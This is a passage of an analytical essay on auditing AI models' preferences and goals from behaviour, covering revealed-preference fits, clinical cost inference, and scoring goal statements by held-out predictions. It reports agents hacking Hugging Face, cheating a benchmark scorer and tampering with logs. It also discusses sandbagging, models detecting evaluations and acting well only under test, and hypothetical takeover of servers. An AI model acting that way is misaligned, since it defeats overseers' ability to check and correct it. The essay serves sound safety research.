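*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) computed this index for a GPT model from 25 decisions in each of several domains. Mazeika and colleagues cite it and two other studies as evidence that language models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites similar work by Seror (2024), who found that models' moral choices were consistent with approximately stable preferences.

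Such results may not generalise far. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. The survey also notes that the theory assumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets, whereas researchers testing a language model have to treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as something like a basket. Palmer (2025) had language models divide money between themselves and someone else. Most favoured equal splits, and he estimated a stronger aversion to inequality than experiments usually find in people. But when he changed the prompt to hide the social context, the models shifted towards keeping more for themselves, so an auditor would have to decide which prompt revealed their preferences.

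An agent that pursues no objective can also pass the test easily. For example, a program that always spends half its budget on apples and half on bread satisfies GARP at any prices, because an agent that maximised the number of apples times the number of loaves would buy exactly the same baskets.

### Offering a model what it prefers

If a model cares about the outcomes it ranks highly, it might work harder to bring them about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

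They first fitted utilities by Mazeika and colleagues' method in four domains. In three of them, each outcome was a number of lives saved from a particular religion, nationality or animal species. The fourth consisted of political policies. They held out 5% of the pairs in each domain, and the fitted utilities predicted the model's choices on those pairs with a mean accuracy of 0.944. The lowest of the 28 fits scored 0.889.

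That figure is impressive, but some of the pairs were easy to predict. In the religion domain, where accuracy was highest at 0.986, every model's top three outcomes saved 1,000 people and its bottom three saved one. An observer who knew only that models prefer to save more people could have predicted many of these choices. The rankings also contained less obvious preferences. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a plain-language account of the experiment, reports that models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

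The researchers then gave the models writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other, with everything else the same. Three other language models, which saw the two texts but not the outcomes, judged which text was better or declared a tie. The researchers excluded ties from the win rates.

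They ran other comparisons through the same procedure to check that it could detect a difference at all:

| First prompt | Second prompt | First text won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
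| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| High-ranked outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference. Asking for effort improved the texts, so the tasks left room for improvement and the judges could detect it. Both prompts in that comparison offered the same funding for a children's hospital, and only one asked for effort. The last row uses the hospital prompt without the request as its baseline. High-ranked outcomes produced no better texts than this baseline, and the request for effort had easily beaten it, so the models weren't already doing their best.

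The fourth row shows that the description of an outcome can affect the quality of the writing. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid. After they removed outright refusals, the remaining texts were worse, and the essays were about 15 words shorter. Zhou and Ackerman compare this to sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

They also looked for explanations that would preserve the link between utility and effort. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably raise the win rate, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% when offered a high-ranked outcome, 59.5% when offered a low-ranked one and 57.3% when offered none.

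The null result is strong evidence against a large average effect, because the top of the interval, 53.6%, is well below the win rate that the word "world-class" achieved. A small effect is harder to rule out. The judges declared a tie on 54% of the 8,400 pairs, which leaves about 140 decided pairs for each combination of model and task. After Zhou and Ackerman's correction for 28 comparisons, a model would have needed a win rate of about 63% on a task to count as responding. It is unsurprising that none did, so the average is the main evidence. The strongest evidence for a small effect comes from the grant abstracts, where texts written for the preferred outcome won 53.8% of the time and were about five words longer. However, the interval for that win rate includes 50%, and the difference in length was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

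In three of the four domains, even the low-ranked outcomes were good ones, such as saving one person instead of 1,000, so a model might work equally hard for low- and high-ranked outcomes. The political domain avoids this problem because its bottom-ranked policies included a nationwide abortion ban and an expanded death penalty, but the researchers found no effect there either.

The experiment jointly tests a reward, which is the fitted utility, and a planner that uses every available means, including better writing, to raise it. The result shows that this pair makes wrong predictions, but not which of the two is wrong. A model might value saving 1,000 lives and have no tendency to write better to save them, just as a person might sincerely want to win a chess tournament and play no better when the prize goes up. The request for effort doesn't settle this, because training teaches models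 to follow instructions, and a model can follow one without linking effort to outcomes.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate behaviour, and so are "not necessarily a safety concern". They note that they did not test the latest frontier models and that other settings might give different results. The conclusion is reasonable for effort on writing tasks, but a preference could also do harm by affecting what a model recommends, which requires no extra effort.

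### Where fitted preferences do carry over

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether the preferences of five unnamed frontier models predict their recommendations, refusals and performance. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 entities that a person might donate to, and separately to rank 36 of them in one answer. The two rankings agreed closely, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.91 for every model (identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0).

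They then had a simulated user ask for help in fresh conversations, without telling the models to act on their preferences:

| Behaviour | Correlation with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Which of two entities the user should donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| How to divide $100,000 between 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing more often when the entity is less preferred | 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Accuracy on reading questions, with a prize for the entity | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, none in two |
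| Performance on multi-step agent tasks | No evidence of an effect |

The near-perfect correlation for donations is less surprising given that "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are similar questions. The donation prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues say may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. The correlation still matters for users, who may not know that the advice follows a ranking nobody chose.

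The reasons that models gave for refusing also varied with their preferences. When three of the models refused to choose between favoured entities, they said in 96% to 99% of cases that the decision was personal. For the least favoured quarter, they gave this reason only 51% to 61% of the time and appealed to neutrality more often. The reason in any single refusal would look sensible, so an auditor would need hundreds of refusals to see the pattern.

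Two models were only slightly more accurate when working for preferred entities, and one was less accurate. Slama and colleagues had set a stricter significance threshold in advance, and the negative correlation met it on the smaller set of questions but not on the larger one. Together with Zhou and Ackerman's results, this suggests that fitted preferences predict what a model says about the outcomes themselves, but predict little about how well it does unrelated work for the entities it prefers.

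An experiment with games narrows down why transfer fails. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models' preferences by the weight they put on their own payoff, their partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The researchers fitted these weights, along with parameters for imperfect choice, to answers to direct questions, then predicted the models' choices in the final round of each game. The predictions missed most consistently on how much money the model would earn for itself, while errors on the partner's payoff and the environment depended on the game and the model. Because no rounds followed, a wrong assumption about the discount factor or about how far ahead the model plans can't explain these errors. The weights might differ between questions and games, or the model might make different kinds of mistake in each,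 but the comparison can't separate these explanations.

### The costs behind a diagnosis

The studies so far fit preferences between outcomes that the model can choose directly. When outcomes are uncertain, the model's choices also depend on its beliefs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured those beliefs separately and then inferred the preferences.

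Their models had to decide from a description of a patient whether the patient had a condition, such as diabetes or structural heart disease, or defer the decision. Let p be the model's probability that the patient has the condition. The researchers assume that a false positive costs the model c_FP, a false negative costs c_FN, and deferring costs c_D. The expected costs are then

- diagnose the condition: (1 − p) · c_FP
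- rule it out: p · c_FN
- defer: c_D

Suppose a model diagnoses the condition instead of ruling it out. If it always picks the cheaper option, then

c_FN / c_FP > (1 − p) / p

If a model diagnoses an illness to which it assigns a 20% probability, its objective must weight a missed illness more than 4 times as heavily as a false alarm. If it assigns a 60% probability, the ratio need only be above 0.67, so the objective may even weight false alarms more heavily than missed illnesses. An auditor who knew only the diagnosis couldn't tell whether the model made it out of caution or because it assigned the illness a high probability.

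Yamin and colleagues therefore gave each model the same clinical evidence in two separate conversations, asking for its probability in one and its decision in the other. They then chose the costs that made the observed decisions most probable, assuming the model is Boltzmann-rational with expected costs in place of rewards. Because β only sets the scale of the costs, they fixed it at 1 and reported only cost ratios.

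To see how well the fitted costs described each model, they counted how often its decision was the cheapest one given its stated probability and those costs. They did the same with the costs that the model gave when asked:

| Model | Model's stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
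| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs describe the models' decisions much better than the stated costs do. For all the models, the stated cost of a missed illness relative to a false alarm tended to be higher than their decisions implied. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably describe their own objectives.

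Two features of the comparison favour the fitted costs. The researchers appear to have fitted these costs to the same decisions they used for scoring, an advantage the stated costs lacked. They also asked the model what the relative costs "should be" in a system for supporting clinical decisions, not which costs it was using. A doctor might believe that a missed illness should count ten times as much as a false alarm, and still make diagnoses that imply a ratio of three. Her answer would honestly reflect her values but not describe how she diagnoses. The model's stated and fitted costs do differ, but this may be a difference between the standard it endorses and the one it follows.

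High consistency can also mean very little. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and any set of costs in which the cost of deferring is low enough will reproduce that. If a model defers on every patient, the data show only that deferring has a lower expected cost than either diagnosis, and the ratio of c_FN to c_FP could be almost anything.

A better test is whether the fitted costs predict the effects of interventions. In one intervention, the researchers told a model which costs to use. They predicted the benefit by replacing the fitted costs with the prescribed ones, keeping the model's beliefs fixed, and calculating how much its total cost would fall if it always took the lowest-cost action. The predicted and actual reductions correlated at 0.56. In the other, they gave the model the correct probability for each patient, and predicted the benefit by changing the beliefs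 and keeping the fitted costs. The correlation was −0.26, so larger predicted benefits tended to go with slightly smaller actual ones.

The paper also reports much higher correlations, of 0.91 for the prescribed costs and 0.75 for the correct probabilities. The researchers obtained these by re-estimating the costs from the decisions the model made after the intervention. This helps explain what an intervention did, but an auditor who wants to predict its effect doesn't have those decisions yet. The forecasts an auditor could have made in advance correlated at 0.56 and −0.26.

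Yamin and colleagues attribute the failure with probabilities to the prompt changing the models' preferences as well as their beliefs. Models given a probability deferred less, so the fitted cost of deferring rose. The models' own probabilities had a similar effect, which is odd, because repeating a stated probability to a model that already acts on it should change nothing. Perhaps the number did change the model's preferences, or perhaps the model had not been acting on that probability, in which case the original fitted costs were wrong because they were based on the wrong beliefs.

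The researchers checked how sensitive the costs are to errors in the stated probabilities. Random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the main cost ratios by at most 2.5%, and averaging five separate answers changed them by less than 2%. These checks cover random errors, so they would not detect a model that consistently gives a probability of 20% but acts as if it were 60%. Its fitted costs would still be wrong by the factor of six calculated above.

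### A motive inferred from an incident

Investigators sometimes infer an agent's motive without fitting preferences to its behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents did this to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated. According to noze's online summary of their report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents were instead trying to understand the benchmark's scorer, the program that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

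The break-in alone fits both motives, since an agent might search the same outside systems for either kind of information. But the investigators also spent six days on site at OpenAI and examined transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning and the messages they sent to each other. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board.

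The order of events is also evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a post by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. Agents that already have a universal cheat have little use for solutions to individual problems, but they need to know what the scorer checks.

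The mathematical results leave out written reasoning, which can be unreliable evidence. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. Messages between agents may be more trustworthy than answers to an auditor, because the agents relied on them to coordinate, but agents can also mislead each other. The inferred motive is also only a means to another goal, presumably a high score. The Decoder reports that METR has called on AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Investigators would need the training records as well as the transcripts to do this.

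An experimenter could test the two accounts of the break-in against each other by giving similar agents the scorer's source code at the start of a sealed simulation. Agents trying to understand the scorer would then have much less reason to look elsewhere, while agents seeking the solutions would still look for them.

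## Whether predicting held-out behaviour can grade claims about goals

A developer can find out how well a language model can play chess by training it on chess and counting its wins. If the model was playing below its ability, the training pushes it to play better, because every game has a result. The developer can't train the model to answer "what are you trying to achieve?" accurately in the same way, because nobody has a correct answer to mark it against. The model's behaviour could serve as a substitute, since a correct claim about its goals should help someone predict what it will do in situations that weren't used to form the claim.

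### Why capabilities are easier to grade

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which test when it would try. Each kind of test is trustworthy only under an assumption:

| Test | What the evaluator must assume | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model as it is | The model isn't gaming the test | Capabilities and goals |
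| Train it on the task by reinforcement learning, then test it | It doesn't avoid the actions that would earn reward | Mainly capabilities |
| Train it on worked examples of the task, then test it | It can't interfere with the way training changes it | Capabilities |
| Check how well people understand its internal workings | Unknown | Possibly goals |

A model could hide a skill from reinforcement learning by never using it, since the training would then have no success to reward. Training on worked examples prevents this, and according to the post, tests that use them should stay reliable until models are well beyond human ability. But these tests can't measure goals, because the training that makes them reliable also makes the model attempt the task. If developers train a model to copy itself onto rented servers and it succeeds, they learn that it can do this, but not whether it would ever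 have tried without the training.

Developers could instead train the model to report its goals, but they would need correct reports to train on. If they reward the reports they find believable, they teach the model to match their beliefs. They can get correct reports by planting goals in a model, but only for goals that somebody thought of planting. Without correct reports to train on, a model may confidently report a goal it doesn't have. *What secret goals does Claude think it has?* follows up a test in which Anthropic's model Claude said its secret goal was to make paperclips. It quotes researchers who find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. They think the model probably borrowed it from the AI characters in the text it learned from.

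### Scoring a goal by its forecasts

The proposal is to grade the claim by the forecasts it supports:

1. Write down a hypothesis about the agent's goal, for example "it tries to do the task the user set".
2. Give the hypothesis to a predictor, which can be a person or another model, with a description of a situation the agent hasn't faced yet. The predictor gives a probability to each thing the agent might do.
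3. Put the agent in that situation, and score the forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what the agent did.
4. Repeat this over many situations. Then select the hypothesis with the best total, or use the total as a reward for training a model to write better hypotheses.

If h is the hypothesis and aᵢ is what the agent did in situation sᵢ, the total is

score(h) = Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, h)

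With this score, a predictor does best on average by reporting its actual probabilities. The difference between two hypotheses' scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, the factor by which the evidence should shift the odds between them. The predictions are scored against the agent's actions, so nobody needs to know its true goal.

Suppose an auditor compares two hypotheses about a coding agent's goal, "do the task" and "please the grader", on 1,000 held-out episodes. In 990 of them, both goals call for the same action, and both hypotheses give that action a probability of 0.95. In the other 10, the goals conflict, for instance because the agent could pass the grader's tests with code that works only on those tests. The agent does the task in all 10. In each of these episodes, "do the task" gave that action a probability of 0.95, and "please the grader" gave it 0.05.

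| | Do the task | Please the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of what the agent did | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Score on the 990 episodes | −50.8 | −50.8 |
| Score on the 10 conflicts | −0.5 | −30.0 |
| Total score | −51.3 | −80.7 |

The likelihood ratio in favour of "do the task" is (0.95/0.05)¹⁰, or 19¹⁰, which is about six trillion, even though the averages look like a tie. An auditor who began by thinking "please the grader" a million times more likely should end up favouring "do the task" by about six million to one. All of this evidence comes from the 10 conflicts, so the ratio would be the same even if there were 99,000 other episodes.

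A high average score on held-out data can therefore provide almost no evidence about which goal is right. For example, the preferences that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices failed to predict how well models wrote for the outcomes they preferred. Sampling the held-out episodes at random isn't enough either. If conflicts make up 1% of episodes, a random sample of 100 will contain none 37% of the time. The auditor has to work out where the hypotheses disagree and test the agent in those situations.

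The six trillion figure assumes that the 10 conflicts are independent. If they are all versions of one scenario, they may provide little more evidence than a single episode, which would give odds of 19. The ratio also compares only the hypotheses considered, as a classifier with a closed list of goals does. If the agent had done the task in 8 of the 10 conflicts and pleased the grader in 2, the ratio would still favour "do the task" by 19⁶, or about 47 million. But a third hypothesis, that the agent does the task in 80% of conflicts, would make those results about 4 times as likely as "do the task" does.

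*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* runs a similar test for beliefs. The researchers asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. From some of the answers, the researchers inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate when the framing of the question, the area, or both were new. A test for goals would be harder, because here the experimenters supplied the goal in 12 of the 16 questions by telling the model what payoffs or decision threshold to use.

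### Conflicts that nobody can stage

The worked example could also include the hypothesis "do the task, unless there is a chance to take permanent control of the company's servers". This gives the same forecasts as "do the task" in all 1,000 episodes, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. It would still be 1 after a million more episodes, because no responsible auditor would offer the agent that chance. The problem is worse given the theorem on new situations, which shows that even an agent with a known goal may act unpredictably where past cases don't overlap with the new one.

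In an essay from a series on how to solve the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith calls the central difficulty in giving AI systems safe motives "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI that could seize control has to turn down its first real opportunity to do so. Developers can't safely test whether it will, and they can't try again if it doesn't.

Carlsmith's answer is partly a behavioural science of AI. Psychologists can run only slow, expensive and ethically limited experiments on people, whereas developers can test an AI on a vast range of safe inputs, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after every change to its training. He imagines a button that displays a summary of everything the AI does across those inputs. He thinks it may not be very hard to reach the point where we would trust an AI of roughly human ability more than a person to refuse world domination. But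 he adds that what ultimately matters is whether the AI is safe, not whether it is safer than a person.

He illustrates the use of held-out situations with an example about American football fans. Suppose an AI has a button that would give it more computing power and help with almost any task, and its developers train it not to press the button. The AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, and the developers want to know whether it will press the button when it does. They can leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of the training, then check whether the AI presses the button with them. If it doesn't, they have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans.

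This is the best reply to the problem of untestable conflicts, because the held-out set then differs from the fitting set in a way that resembles the change the auditor cares about. But the reply depends mostly on that resemblance. If a goal statement correctly predicts the agent's behaviour in 20 different kinds of new situation, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 21/22, or about 95%, that it will do so in the next kind. This assumes the next kind is no more unusual than the first 20. A real chance to seize power might be much more unusual, and a 5% risk would be far too high even if it weren't. Carlsmith accepts that safe tests may miss what matters about dangerous situations, and suspects that some step into the unknown will always remain.

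He also recommends that developers avoid making an AI more capable at the same time as they first give it dangerous options, because new capabilities are likely to change its psychology in less predictable ways. An auditor's score therefore applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, and a more capable successor needs new tests.

### Agents that recognise a test

The football example assumes that the AI isn't deliberately misleading its developers. If it is, its goal might be "do the task if this might be a test, and please the grader otherwise". This hypothesis predicts the same behaviour as "do the task" in every conflict that the agent recognises as staged. Redwood Research judged it plausible that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview often knew it was being evaluated during capability tests.

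Staged temptations, which are situations made to look to the agent like real opportunities, can provide strong evidence even if they don't fool the agent every time, as long as there are enough of them. Suppose one staged conflict in five fools the agent. Under the two-faced hypothesis, the agent then does the task with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 under "do the task". If the agent does the task in all of 10 such conflicts, the likelihood ratio in favour of "do the task" is about 8, and after 30 it is over 500.

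This calculation depends on the auditor knowing that some disguises work. *When can we trust model evaluations?* gives a reason to doubt it. A cautious agent can assume that everything is a test until it sees proof that a tester couldn't fake, such as the factors of a very large number that nobody today can factorise, which the agent can check by multiplying. If the agent behaves this way, no disguise works and the ratio stays at 1, however many conflicts the auditor stages.

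Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on staged temptations either. He suggests that changing the AI's beliefs internally might work better than building elaborate fake worlds, and that adding random noise to its internal activity might reveal tendencies it is trying to hide. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values, revealed habits* offers an easier improvement for ordinary tests. It argues that current ethical benchmarks leave "a trail of breadcrumbs" and should instead bury the ethical issue among unrelated details. A benchmark question about animal welfare that mentions little else makes its purpose obvious, whereas an agent booking a hotel may not notice that one option includes a bullfight.

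A failed test, unlike a passed one, remains informative even if the agent knows about tests. An agent that hides its goals has little reason to fake a bad one, although it might misbehave by accident or play along with a scenario that reads like fiction.

### Whether the goal adds anything to the forecast

An observer could also predict behaviour without mentioning goals, for example by training a model on the agent's past actions. If this direct predictor does as well as the goal statement, the statement may be decoration. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, show how easily this can happen. They asked 12 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. In one, the model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, for each of many academic subjects. The researchers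 then measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, and compared it with forecasts from other sources:

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about a conflict between its values | 0.09 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own past results | 0.19 |
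| Another model, shown the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Knowing how other models behave was far more useful than a model's reports about itself. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about "you". When a high rate of a behaviour was harmful, they estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general. The most capable models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

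A goal statement such as "it wants to be helpful" could therefore earn a high score because it fits nearly every AI assistant. An auditor can correct for this by subtracting a baseline:

gain(h) = score(h) − score(baseline)

The baseline could be the same predictor given the same situations but no goal statement, or a statement written for a different model. Blandfort and Pawar caution against requiring self-reports to predict better than the behaviour of other models does, because that behaviour also shows how much there is to know about any one model. On their test of general knowledge, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to a model, so even a perfect account of one model could add very little. On tests of whether agents follow company policies, the share was as high as 97%.

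Goal statements should have the greatest advantage over direct predictors when the situation changes. If someone moves the gem to the left, a direct predictor trained only on the corridor robot's past walks will forecast another step to the right. The hypothesis "get the gem" forecasts a step to the left, so the robot's next step will show which forecast is correct. The study of beliefs provides some evidence that simple explanations transfer. A model with one inferred belief and a simple rule for turning it into choices predicted as well as more flexible versions and carried over to new areas.

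The score can also include simplicity directly, by adding the length of a statement to the length of the message needed to record the agent's actions given the statement's forecasts. A lower total is better. In the worked example, the 10 conflicts gave an advantage of a factor of six trillion, or about 42 bits. By Claude Shannon's estimate, English carries roughly one bit per letter, so that advantage would justify adding about 40 letters to a statement. This is enough for "unless the user objects", but not for the list of special cases that a direct predictor presented as a goal would need.

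Sceptics of goal talk might expect the gain to be close to zero. *Stated values, revealed habits* suggests that "values" may be a misleading metaphor from human psychology, because language models' behaviour depends so much on context. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and doubt that any measure of goal-directedness is objective. By contrast, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that an AI can hardly succeed at long tasks in a surprising world unless it keeps returning to some target despite obstacles, and that this is wanting in a behavioural sense. If the sceptics are right, goal statements should add little in unfamiliar contexts, however capable the agent, whereas if wanting comes with competence, the gain should grow as agents become better at long tasks.

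*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar behavioural view, treating a model's traits, including its intentions, as consistent patterns of behaviour. On that view, the consistent pattern behind a high gain across many situations is the intention itself rather than a symptom of it. An auditor worried about concealed goals can't accept this for patterns observed only in tests, but might accept it for behaviour across all situations, including those nobody can set up in a test.

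### Who interprets the statement

Someone has to interpret a goal statement before it yields any predictions. Suppose the statement is "be helpful", and a user asks the agent to delete records that the user may later need. A predictor who takes helpfulness to mean obedience might give deletion a probability of 0.9, while one who takes it to mean serving the user's interests might give it 0.2. If the agent deletes the records, the statement gets a log score (natural log) of −0.1 with the first predictor and −1.6 with the second.

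The goal statement acts as the reward and the predictor acts as the planner, so the impossibility theorem applies to them too. "Be unhelpful", read by a predictor who expects agents to do the opposite of what they want, scores exactly as well as "be helpful" read normally. Fixing the predictor in advance is a normative assumption, but a reasonable one, because goal statements are usually meant to inform people who read them in the ordinary way.

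An auditor can also measure how much the score depends on interpretation by giving the statement to several predictors and reporting the spread of their scores. The predictors shouldn't know which model they are forecasting, since they might use prior knowledge of it. If the score stays about the same across predictors, the information must be in the statement's wording.

Training makes this problem worse, because a writer and a predictor trained together could develop a private code in which an odd phrase stands for a long list of behaviours. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* warns of the same danger for beliefs, where a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it were flexible enough. It restricts the rule so that a stronger belief in an event always makes the model more likely to choose the action that suits that event. An equivalent rule for goals would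 give a higher probability to actions that serve the stated goal better. Someone would still have to judge which action serves the goal better, and people disagree about that most in the conflicts that matter.

Some motives may not fit into ordinary language. The forum post *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* compares describing them to describing an author's style in prose. You could list the grammatical habits and favourite words, but would struggle to explain briefly how they interact. A low score might then mean that the statement described a real motive poorly. The post proposes a way to produce richer descriptions, called "inverse constitution learning". Developers sometimes train models on a constitution, a document that sets out which priorities take precedence. Inverse constitution learning would use a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity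 to reconstruct the constitution it follows in effect.

The important part of such a reconstruction is how it ranks the drives. A list of drives such as helpfulness and avoiding harm would fit almost any assistant, but a claim that one gives way to the other at a particular point can be used to predict behaviour on either side of that point. Rankings suit the held-out test well because their distinctive predictions are about conflicts between drives, which is where the evidence is.

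### Checks on strategy and on internal representations

*From personas to intentions* starts from the claim that behaviour is often consistent with more than one intention, so it also calls for evidence from the model's internals and from interventions where competing hypotheses predict different results. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) defend behavioural testing but agree that outcomes alone are not enough evidence. They give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by finding out what the other side values and the other by making threats. Recording the conversation, rather than just the discount, lets a test distinguish them.

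Cherep and colleagues also describe walking robots in simulation. A very simple controller that swings the legs in a fixed rhythm can compete with a learned one on the usual benchmarks. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the learned controller gets much worse, but the simple one keeps working because it doesn't use the sensors. The perturbation reveals a difference in how the controllers work without anyone inspecting their internals. Cherep and colleagues present such tests as a complement to interpretability. An auditor can test claims about goals in the same way, by predicting how the agent will respond to perturbations as well as what it will achieve.

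To use internal evidence about an agent's goals, researchers have to decide which internal state counts as a desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the usual method, which is to choose a candidate state and check whether it performs the functions we associate with a belief, a desire or an intention. One obvious function of a desire is to produce the right choices, so this check also relies on behaviour and is not an independent test of claims about goals.

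Internal access is still valuable because it adds new situations to predict. If the coding agent is trying to please the grader, suppressing its representation of the grader should change what it does in the 10 conflicts and make little difference in the other 990 episodes. If it is trying to do the task, the suppression shouldn't matter in either. The auditor can write down both forecasts beforehand and score them like any others. Changing representations could even let the auditor test predictions about some situations that nobody can stage, for example by making the agent represent a test as real. But finding the right representation is difficult. In the grid-world study, probes could read the agent's position from the model's activations, but replacing those activations in a single layer didn't change its moves.

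### Training on the score

The last step of the proposal uses the score to choose or produce better statements, which can make the test unreliable. Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 meaningless statements, each with an even chance of correctly predicting the agent's action in any conflict. With 10 conflicts, there is a 62% chance that at least one statement will predict all 10 correctly. The auditor therefore needs to test the chosen statement on conflicts that weren't used to choose it. If conflicts are hard to stage, this may limit how many statements an auditor can compare.

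Training an agent to describe itself can change the behaviour it is describing. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they had trained on, but the improvement didn't transfer broadly to other kinds. The training also changed the behaviour they had trained on, so each model was partly describing its earlier self. An agent could even raise its score by becoming easier to predict. That might be welcome, but the training would then have changed the agent's goals instead of revealing them.

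It is safer to leave the agent alone and train a separate model to write the statements. This means giving up the agent's own statements, but that may matter little, since an outside model with the same record made better forecasts than the model itself. Carlsmith makes a related point about methods for catching AI systems that only pretend to be safe. Training a system until the method no longer flags it may just teach it to hide better. Using the method only to check the finished system creates much less pressure to hide, though repeatedly checking and retraining still creates some.

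### What the score does grade

One success can be enough to establish a capability. For example, a model that breaks into a server once has shown that it can break into that server. Claims about goals are usually general, such as "it won't cheat to please the grader", so no number of successful tests can establish them, but a few clear failures can refute them. The held-out score is therefore much better for ruling out claims about goals than for confirming them.

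When a statement passes the test, its score supports only the claim that these predictors, given the statement, forecast the behaviour of this version of the agent in these kinds of conflict better than they would from general knowledge of AI systems. This result is useful because two auditors can check it and the developer's statement can fail. The score doesn't show whether the statement holds in other kinds of conflict, or whether the stated goal causes the behaviour.

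An auditor should therefore report the gain for each kind of conflict instead of a single average. For the coding agent, the auditor might report that "do the task" correctly predicted behaviour in 48 of 50 staged conflicts between the task and the grader, and in 12 of 20 between the task and the user's privacy. The auditor might also report that nobody had staged a conflict between the task and the agent's continued operation that the agent was likely to believe was real.
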